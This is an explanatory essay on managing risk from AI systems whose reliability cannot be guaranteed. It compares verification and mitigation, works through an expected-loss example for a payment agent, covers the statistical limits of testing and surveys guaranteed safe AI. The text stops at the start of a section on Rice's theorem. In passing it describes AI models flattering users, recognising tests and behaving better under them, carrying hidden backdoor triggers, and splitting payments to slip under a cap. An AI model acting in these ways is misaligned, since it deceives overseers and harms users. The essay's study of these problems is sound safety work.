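# Mitigation and verification as ways to manage risk from AI systems whose reliability cannot be guaranteed

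## What verification and mitigation each do to risk

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn their behaviour from large amounts of data rather than following rules written by their developers. Developers cannot work out from a system's internals what it will do in every situation, which matters more as these systems take on work with consequences. AI agents, for instance, take actions through software tools. They can send a message, change a file or place an order, often with nobody watching, and some of their actions will be wrong.

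People who deploy AI systems whose reliability cannot be guaranteed have two broad ways to manage the risk. Verification means producing evidence, by proof, analysis or testing, that a system meets a stated requirement. Mitigation means any measure that keeps a failure from causing harm or reduces the harm. A company can use both on the same system. People disagree about how much verification can establish for these systems, and therefore about where further effort would do the most good.

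### Terms

Verification needs something to verify against. Engineers call it the specification: the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, sum up verification in the question "did I build the system right?" They keep it apart from validation, for which the question is "did I build the right system?" An electrician who goes through a new house and compares the wiring with the building code is verifying it. Whether the sockets are where the family will want them is a matter for validation. (Diplomats also use the word verification for checking that states comply with a treaty, which is a different subject.)

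Testing, the most familiar form of verification, means running the system on some cases and observing what happens. Pressing the button on a smoke alarm, for example, is a test. The results describe the cases tried, and statistics limits how far anyone can generalize from them to other cases.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a specification in every case the model allows. For example, an engineer can describe the controller for the traffic lights at a crossing as a list of states and the permitted steps between them, then prove that no sequence of steps leads to green in both directions at once. The proof covers every permitted sequence, while watching the lights for a month would cover only the sequences that occurred in that month. But the proof applies only to the engineer's description, so a badly wired lamp can still show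 green when it should not.

A seat belt is an everyday mitigation. It doesn't prevent a crash, but it makes the injuries less severe. Some authors use the word more broadly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk mitigation to include any control or countermeasure that reduces an identified risk, which would include extra training of the model itself. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing mitigation with verification, because it separates making a system fail less often from making its failures less harmful.

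Containment is mitigation that limits what a system can reach or do, whatever it tries. A playpen similarly keeps a toddler away from the stairs without controlling what the child attempts inside it. Resilience is the capacity of an organisation or a society to withstand harm and recover from it. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. One of its examples of recovery is an organisation that rebuilds its computers from offline backups after a cyberattack instead of paying a ransom.

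### Reliability and safety

A good deal of confusion about AI comes from conflating reliability (how often a component errs) with safety (whether harm results).

The textbook chapter *Safety*, on software products that contain machine learning, uses safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank that holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can make the system safe even with thinner, less reliable walls. The chapter recommends treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable component, like the thin wall, and designing the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do not cause accidents.

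A component can meet its specification exactly and still cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish component failures, where a part breaks or errs, from system failures, where parts that each meet their requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. The requirements may also be faulty. Their examples, some of which mix the two types, include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software. If every part already meets its requirements, checking the parts against the same requirements again won't reveal what caused the harm.

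The specification is an especially weak point for AI. Nobody can write down in full what a correct answer to an arbitrary request would be, so developers train on a stand-in for it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) gives the example of a chatbot that developers train to say things its users approve of. It learns to pander to each user's opinions and still performs well on its training objective.

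Bloomfield and Rushby also name the steps between a defect and a disaster. A fault is the cause, an error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is a departure of the whole system from the behaviour that people specified or expected. Suppose a train has a worn speed sensor. The wear is a fault, and the wrong speed in the controller's memory is an error. If the controller compares the reading with a second sensor and corrects it, no failure follows. If it does not, the train may still halt by itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby would call a safe failure, or it may crash. Engineers can therefore keep the sensor from wearing out, catch the wrong reading, make the train stop when its speed is uncertain, or have a way to recover from a crash and revise the signalling afterwards. Verification applies mostly at the start of this sequence, where engineers try to avoid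 faults and justify the claim that they have done so, and mitigation applies to everything after that.

### A formula for expected loss

An example makes the comparison exact, using figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A company lets an AI agent change its records and issue payments. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day, or 3.65 million a year. One of the company's safeguards is a guard, a simpler component that checks the actions of a complex one and can block or replace them. Here the guard is a short program that holds back any payment to an account the company has never paid before.

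Engineers usually take risk to be the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. For the agent, the frequency splits into three factors:

- N is the number of actions in a year.
- p is the failure probability per action: the chance that one action is a harmful error, meaning one that will do harm if nothing stops it.
- q is the escape probability: the chance that a failure gets past every safeguard.
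- L is the average loss from one failure that escapes.

Then

expected yearly loss = N × p × q × L.

Let p be 1 in 100,000, q be 1 in 100 and L be 100,000 dollars. The agent makes 3.65 million ÷ 100,000 = 36.5 harmful errors a year. The safeguards stop 99 in 100 of them, so 0.365 a year escape. At 100,000 dollars each, the expected loss is 36,500 dollars a year.

That last figure is an average over many years, and no single year's loss will match it. An escaped failure happens about once every 2.7 years. If failures occur independently, the company loses nothing in roughly seven years out of ten and 100,000 dollars or more in each of the others. The average is a fair guide for a firm that can absorb such a loss, but a poor one if a single loss would ruin the firm, and a worse one if the harm falls on other people and nobody can undo it.

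Mitigation lowers q and L. The guard on payments lowers q, as does a clerk who reviews unusual changes or any other layer that a failure would have to get past. Two layers that each miss one failure in ten give an escape probability of 1 in 100 if their misses are independent. Stacking imperfect safeguards in this way is called defence in depth, which the *International AI Safety Report* compares to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. A cap on the size of a payment lowers L, and so does a database that keeps old versions of each record, because staff can reverse a bad change before it causes much loss.

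Because the four factors are multiplied together, cutting any one of them to a tenth cuts the expected loss to a tenth. Cutting p to 1 in a million, q to 1 in 1,000 or L to 10,000 dollars would each reduce the expected loss to 3,650 dollars. The formula does not show which of these changes is cheapest or which are possible, and it leaves out what the agent earns for the company and what the safeguards cost to run.

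p counts actions that would do harm, which are not the same as actions that depart from the specification. Suppose the specification requires the agent to pay every invoice that matches an open order, and a fraudster copies the number of a real order onto a false invoice. The agent pays it, as specified. A verifier who counts departures from the specification records a success, but the true p includes the payment because it does harm. So even a perfect measurement of how often the agent breaks its specification may understate how often it does harm.

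### How verification affects the loss

Verifying an agent provides information about p but does not change p or any other term in the formula. It reduces the loss only when the result leads someone to repair the agent, restrict it or decide not to deploy it.

Suppose the company believes that p is 1 in 100,000, but careful testing shows that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then 365,000 dollars a year, as it was before the test, though the company did not know it. If the managers do not act on the result, they have paid for the test and gained nothing. If the developers find and repair the cause, so that p falls to 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to 36,500 dollars. A payment cap that reduced the average loss to 10,000 dollars would achieve the same without changing p, and so would cutting the agent's work to 1,000 actions a day. Withdrawing the agent would eliminate both the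 loss and the agent's earnings. The payment cap is a mitigation, so verification may be valuable partly because it shows where mitigation is worth buying.

A favorable test result also affects risk only through the decision it leads to, and that decision can increase risk. Suppose testing persuades the company that p is only 1 in 10 million, so it removes all the safeguards to save money and time. Every failure now escapes, so q is 1. If the finding is right, the expected loss is 36,500 dollars, the same as with safeguards and the higher failure rate. If the finding is wrong and p is still 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 3.65 million dollars, and the company would have been better off without the test.

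AI developers have built this link between findings and decisions into their own rules as if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the developer adds stronger security and closer monitoring. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025, some of them because testing could not rule out that a model had crossed such a threshold. Adding safeguards is perhaps the best use of an inconclusive result.

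Finding a problem does not always lead to action that reduces the risk. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) notes that a company that discovers worrying behaviour may escalate it quickly or play it down in favour of other priorities, and that the resulting risk depends in large part on this choice. It adds that some AI companies have recently revised their safety frameworks when a model crossed an earlier threshold. There may be good reasons for such a revision, but it does not change the expected loss if the system and its safeguards stay the same. Good decisions also depend on what evaluations detect. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 reportedly missed that GPT-4o flattered users excessively, to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour in some of them.

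### Two positions

For frontier models, the most capable AI models, nobody can currently supply a value of p that deserves much confidence when the stakes are high. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio and colleagues, July 2026) states that current formal and quantitative techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, and that established testing methods do not support high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks.

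One conclusion is to invest in verification until stronger claims become possible. Its supporters see the current limits as a gap in methods that research may close. The Singapore Consensus describes the goal as quantitative bounds on the likelihood of particular behaviours, like the assurances that industry already demands for jet engines and nuclear reactors. The routes it lists include building systems from smaller verified components and distilling what a model has learned into ordinary code. The case for this investment is strongest when nobody could contain or reverse a harm, because reducing its probability, p, is then almost the only way to lower the risk.

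The other approach is to assume that the AI will sometimes fail and to design the surrounding system accordingly. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They argue that strong assurance of a component requires a thorough understanding of how it works inside, which is currently infeasible for systems that learn from data. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) supports layered protection on the more general ground that no single safety technique guarantees enough safety.

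Bloomfield and Rushby call the opposing view the trustworthiness perspective, and they describe a spectrum between the two views, along which engineers rely more or less on the AI itself to behave well. At one extreme, a company that ran the payment agent with no safeguards would need p to be 1 in 10 million to keep its expected loss at 36,500 dollars. At the other, a company that did not rely on the AI at all would have to assume that every action was a harmful error, and its safeguards could let through no more than 1 in 10 million.

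## How much reliability testing can show

An agent that makes no harmful errors in its tests may have a very low failure probability, or it may have been lucky. To estimate the chance of such luck, suppose that testers draw the test actions at random from the agent's real work and that failures occur independently. If p is the failure probability per action, the chance of one clean action is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean actions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) for small p. An agent with p = 3/n would therefore have only about a 5% chance of a clean record, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

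After n trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 3/n, but not that it is any lower. For example, 300 trials without a failure support the claim that p is below 1 in 100. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

If the payment agent completes 30,000 test actions without a harmful error, the company can claim that p is below 1 in 10,000. At 10,000 actions a day, that still allows about one harmful action a day. To claim fewer than one a year, the company needs about 11 million actions without a harmful error, which is three years of operation. In general, claiming less than one failure in a given period requires three times that period without a failure.

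An agent can also meet a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000 actions and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is just under the target, it has only about a 5% chance of completing the required 300,000 actions without a failure. If its true rate is 1 in a million, the chance is 74%. To have a good chance of passing, developers therefore need an agent with a failure rate roughly ten times lower than the target. A single failure raises the number of actions required from 300,000 to about 474,000.

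### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known reliability target, from civil aviation, is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight (regulators assess software by other means). By the 3/n rule, showing through testing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for a single machine or 342 years for a thousand machines running in parallel. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a system that just met it would have about a 1 in 10 chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

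In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether better statistics could avoid such long tests. One method is to record how the failure rate falls as developers repair the bugs that testers find, then fit a curve to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would wait about 340,000 years to see one. Across the six programs, the predicted wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000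 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

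Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could then measure each version's modest failure rate and multiply to get the very low combined rate.

Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm the independence without testing for as long as the original claim required. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. With independent failures, any two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If their programmers made similar mistakes, the true figure might be once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure in either case, and testers who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability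 several hundredfold. There was already evidence of such dependence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. (Layers of safeguards can share failures in the same way.)

Butler and Finelli's figures imply that a system receiving one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the flight target, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. An AI agent may be closer to this kind of system, since a company can run many copies at once on simulated payments and get through 11 million actions much faster than in three years of real work.

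Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the procedure that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted. The second doubt is serious for AI agents because a program or another AI model has to do most of the judging. A person who took one minute to judge each of 11 million actions would need about 90 working years. If the program or model misses half of all harmful errors at random, the upper limit on p doubles, but if it misses one kind of error every time, the clean record sets no limit on errors of that kind.

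Littlewood and Strigini still considered the basic message of their earlier paper valid. How low a failure rate can be shown depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, so they rejected the reading that no software can ever be shown to fail less often than, say, once in 10,000 demands. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10 million demands, and the one for a newer British reactor design needed no more than 1 in a billion.

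### What other evidence can add

The 3/n rule leaves out what people knew before the test, which Bayesian statistics can include. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first worked out what happens when the assessor knows nothing. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, and give every value of λ the same weight, which is called a flat prior. After t₀ hours without failure, the weight on each λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀), because high failure rates make a clean record unlikely. The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the weights gives

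chance of t more failure-free hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a billion clean hours must first observe a billion. The flat prior also gives a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t₀, which matches the 3/n rule.

A more favourable prior shortens the test, but the assessor needs evidence to justify it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants to show that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The assessor essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test begins. A developer's track record provides only limited support for such a prior. If all n products built with a method have been reliable enough, and the assessor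 began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next product will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes in ten attempts, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short.

Assessors can seldom defend a complete prior. They may be able to justify 90% confidence that a system meets some target, but not a particular way of dividing up the remaining 10%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach that became known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then draws the conclusion from the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

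Suppose the payment company needs to show that p is below 1 in 100,000. Before testing, its engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that p is no more than 1 in a million. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly 1 in a million and the other 10% just above 1 in 100,000, since a much worse agent would soon fail in testing. After n clean actions, the odds that the agent meets the requirement are 9 × e^(0.000009n) to 1. They reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence, after about 83,000 clean actions, almost three quarters fewer than the 300,000 required by the 3/n rule. Engineers who were only 50% sure before testing would need 327,000, and those who were 10% sure would need 571,000, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed here.

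Failure-free testing supports a much stronger claim if the assessor already has some confidence that the software has no faults at all. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general formula for the lowest probability of future failure-free operation consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs and the test results. Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that a program is faultless and assumes nothing else. After any number of demands without a failure, the formula gives at least an 83% chance that the next equally long run will also be failure-free, compared with 50% under the flat prior. An assessor who is 90% sure can claim at least 97%.

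A mathematical proof might justify such a belief about a short program, but it's hard to see what could justify it for a large AI model. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) cites philosophers of science who note that no established theory explains how deep learning models generalize beyond their training data. Assessors therefore lack the kind of prior evidence that would help them most.

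Reliability calculations can also be too optimistic if they assume that failures occur independently. Salako and Zhao (2022) dropped this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A self-driving car that enters a sudden storm, for example, may make several mistakes in a row. They found that unless assessors start with enough confidence in a system, a growing record without failures will eventually lower their confidence. This can happen because an unreliable system whose failures come in clusters can run without failing for a very long time while conditions stay easy, whereas a fairly reliable system with independent failures would be expected to fail at some point in the same period. A very long run without failures can therefore become evidence that a system is the unreliable kind.

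The level of detail in the data matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the records show that the monitor failed but not how, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to interpret the records cautiously.

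### Why AI systems are harder to test

AI models are far less reliable on long tasks than these targets require. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a probability of 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls these lengths time horizons. At its 80% horizon, a model fails one attempt in five, which is 20,000 times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Most of these failures would do no harm, so the rate is not a measurement of p, but it gives a sense of how far models are from the targets. If the chance of failure built up evenly over a task, a model with an 80% horizon of one hour would reach 99.999% reliability only on tasks that take a person about a sixth of a second. That assumption is crude, so the result should not be taken literally. Long tasks are also harder to test in large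 numbers, because each trial takes so much work. Completing all of 200 long tasks would only support a claim that the model fails less than 1.5% of the time.

The calculations so far are also valid only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more dependable at one site than at another. This problem is worse for general-purpose AI because users keep finding new uses for it. If the company tests its agent on domestic invoices and then expands abroad, the 30,000 clean actions are weak evidence of how reliably the agent will handle foreign invoices.

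Some users also choose their inputs to cause a failure. Suppose one invoice in 10 million contains wording that makes the agent pay the wrong account. Random testing will almost certainly miss it, and honest suppliers will hardly ever trigger it. A fraudster who discovers the wording can put it in every invoice, and for those invoices the failure probability p is close to 1. Testers can hire people to search for such inputs, but a search that finds none doesn't establish a failure rate, because the next attacker may search differently.

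Updates limit how much evidence can accumulate. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse it can make the system. If the company replaces the model every 90 days, each version performs at most 900,000 actions. If none of those actions is harmful, the record supports a claim of 12 harmful actions a year at best, and the company can make that claim only on the day it retires the version. Salako and Muhammad describe statistical results that let assessors use the earlier record if they can justify believing that the new version is an improvement, but that belief is hard to test for a newly trained model.

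Running many copies produces more data, but the copies share their faults. A thousand agents facing the same unusual event are not a thousand independent trials, because they may all fail together. Carchidi gives an example from San Francisco in December 2025, when a power outage disabled traffic signals and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. The remote staff who assist the cars appear to have been overwhelmed, and Waymo halted its service for the day. An average failure rate per mile would not have shown that so many cars could fail at the same time.

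Finally, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Ordinary software can also behave differently under test, but usually because the set-up differs by accident. An AI model may notice clues such as an implausible company name or a task that is too tidy. Suppose the payment agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only the other 3,000 of its 30,000 clean actions are evidence about its behaviour at work. The company can then claim only that p is below 1 in 1,000, which allows ten harmful actions a day. In practice, testers do not know what share of the tests the agent recognised, so they cannot make this correction with confidence. More tests of the same kind do not help if the agent recognises all of them.

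### Gathering evidence in use

Limited deployment avoids some of these problems because it tests the system on real work. Self-driving cars are the best-documented attempt to gather evidence this way.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate the same rate, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the study, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which follows from the 3/n rule if each mile counts as a trial. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. According to GlobalSpec, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. Fortune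 (2016) quoted a RAND researcher as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the lower figure. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, the total was a little over 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% reduction implies about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would normally produce seven or eight, the difference is far too large to be chance.

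These are the company's own figures, but they are based on crash reports that federal rules require and other researchers can check. Waymo adjusted the human crash rates for the types of road and the parts of each city where its cars drive. It did not correct them for serious crashes that nobody reported to the police, which probably makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo. A peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles, described in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

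The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that the cars are no deadlier than people. At the spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, reaching the 8.8 billion miles would take about 40 more years, though a growing fleet would shorten that. The 271 million miles also combine successive versions of the software, so they describe the programme as a whole better than the version now on the road.

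Limited deployment worked for Waymo because serious crashes are common enough to count and human drivers set a fairly modest standard. At 25 miles an hour, the human death rate in RAND's study comes to about 270 deaths in a billion hours, while aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in the same number of hours. People already accept the risk of ordinary driving, so a cautious trial of driverless cars did not expose them to harm on a much larger scale.

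The same approach could work for the payment agent if the company can afford the errors it makes along the way. To show that p is below 1 in 100,000, the company must observe 300,000 actions. If p is about that high, it should expect three harmful errors. At 100,000 dollars each, these would cost 300,000 dollars without safeguards. Safeguards that stop 99 errors in 100 would reduce the average cost to 3,000 dollars. Mitigation thus makes the evidence cheaper to collect, provided that the company also counts the errors its safeguards catch. Salako and Muhammad describe a staged version of this approach for self-driving cars, in which operators expand use only as far as the record of safe driving so far supports. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, developers can collect evidence this way only if the catastrophe has milder, more frequent precursors that they can count instead.

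## What a mathematical proof about an AI system covers

A fraudster can search for the rare wording that random testing misses. If the company could prove that its agent never pays an account outside an approved list, whatever the invoice contains, searching harder would not help the fraudster. A proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones, including those an adversary picks.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues against relying on tests alone, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone who tampers with a model can also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't already know it. An AI that recognises tests poses the same problem, because it effectively chooses the cases in which it misbehaves. A proof that covers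 every input holds whether or not the AI can tell a test from real work.

Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. A proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. The company could therefore accept a proof from an AI it doesn't trust at all. If the checker is sound, a false proof will fail however clever the AI that wrote it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

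Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. They compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better structural theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

Their proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that determines how well the AI satisfies the specification, assuming the world model is right.

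For the payment agent, the world model would describe what the bank does with a payment order and what suppliers and fraudsters can send. It need not predict the fraudsters. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, and requiring the guarantee to hold for every behaviour in the set. Suppose the model allows any share of fraudulent invoices up to 1 in 1,000, and lets the fraudsters write whatever they like on them. The specification is that the agent pays no fraudulent invoice. Suppose also that the verifier can prove that the agent pays a fraudulent invoice with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, whatever it says. The worst case is then

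1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million per invoice.

This is an upper limit on fraud's contribution to p, the failure probability per action. To support the same figure by testing, the company would need to process 30 million invoices without an error, which would take more than eight years at 10,000 a day.

In the formal definition, a policy π is a rule that gives the AI's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, based on everything the AI has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy causes a forbidden outcome. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π,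 m), and the system qualifies if the result falls within limits that society has agreed on.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a black-box simulator trained on data, a causal model audited by experts, or a description proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and automated searches for bad inputs at levels 4 and 5. They count only the top three levels as strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier can stop at any time and output how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier produces a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no higher than the bound. At level 10, people can also read and follow the proof.

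The world model is probably the hardest part for an AI that deals with people or the economy. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to build such models, perhaps by having language models write them as programs that people can inspect. They acknowledge that learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, so they want the guarantee to include uncertainty about the model itself. They also want monitors that check, while the AI is running, for signs that the model is wrong. If a monitor finds one, a simpler backup system takes over.

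Some people doubt that anybody could model the world well enough for such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate models are possible. That inference seems hasty, because a planner needs to find only one course of action that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's own model might also be in a form that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model those assumptions are at least written down, where a regulator can dispute them.

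### The difficulty of specifying harm

A verifier can only check a property that somebody has stated precisely. "Never pay an account outside this list" is easy to state precisely, but "never give harmful advice" is not, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on their circumstances. A developer might instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, which nobody has for a black-box model.

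Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. It needs a causal model, which shows how the outcome would have differed if somebody had acted differently. It also needs a score for each outcome and a default score, which represents what the person could normally expect. An action causes harm if

- the outcome scores below the default, and
- a different action would have led to a better outcome.

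Suppose a supplier can normally expect payment within 30 days, and the agent pays after 90. The agent has harmed the supplier, because the supplier is worse off than under the default and would have been better off if the agent had paid on time. If the agent refuses a supplier's request for payment in advance, the supplier may be disappointed but is no worse off than under the default, so the agent has not harmed it.

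The definition is clear once someone has supplied the default and the scores, but much of the disagreement about harm is over what those should be. If everyone pays a supplier late, for example, the default may be payment in 60 days or in 30, depending on whether "normal" means what usually happens or what the contract requires. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves describe applying the definition in a complex world model as a challenge, "to put it mildly".

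Developers can instead specify something simpler that usually goes along with harm. This works less well when a capable system optimises against the simpler measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the rule forbids payments over 10,000 dollars, an agent with a strong incentive to move more money can split the amount into several smaller payments. Developers also cannot simply learn the specification from people's choices, because many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices, and in most cases even unlimited data would not single out the right one.

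Specifying the behaviour of the whole system, rather than of the AI inside it, can help. No one can define precisely what it means for a camera image to contain a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to define in terms of positions and speeds. Engineers can also choose a rule that is stricter than necessary, such as refusing all payments to new accounts. Such a rule may be easy to verify, but it also blocks harmless payments.

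### Provable safety as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Both also contributed to the more cautious proposal for guaranteed safe AI, which presents proof as one part of a portfolio and accepts bounds on probability as well as absolute proofs.

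Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms, which other AI tools then turn into proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. A global standard would require powerful computers to run only programs with such a proof. They apply the idea to equipment as well. To release an engineered virus, a terrorist group might need a design program, a DNA synthesiser and drones. Each would work only if given a proof that the requested action was safe, so the group would have to defeat the checks on all of them.

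They expect researchers to extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and verify that code rather than the network. They think neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, look too messy inside for formal verification. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described doing this for a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method produced a Python program from the network, and his group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He called it a toy example. Addition has a short specification and a short algorithm, and there may be no comparably short program for what a language model does when it reads an invoice.

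The argument that proof is the only path depends on what counts as a guarantee. If only a proof counts, the claim is close to true by definition. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system without a proof of safety very likely has weaknesses, which a hostile AGI will find. This empirical claim is less certain, because a system may be safe even if nobody can prove it, or its weaknesses may take too many resources to exploit. Their plan also requires nearly every powerful computer in the world to enforce the standard, since a hostile AI could run on one that did not.

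Others doubt that such proofs are possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that an AGI with a proof of safety would need more computation than is feasible. He added that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. The second worry is less pressing, because today's theories are extremely accurate under the conditions in which computers operate.

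### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics go further and hold that proofs of AI safety are mathematically impossible. They usually cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It states that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

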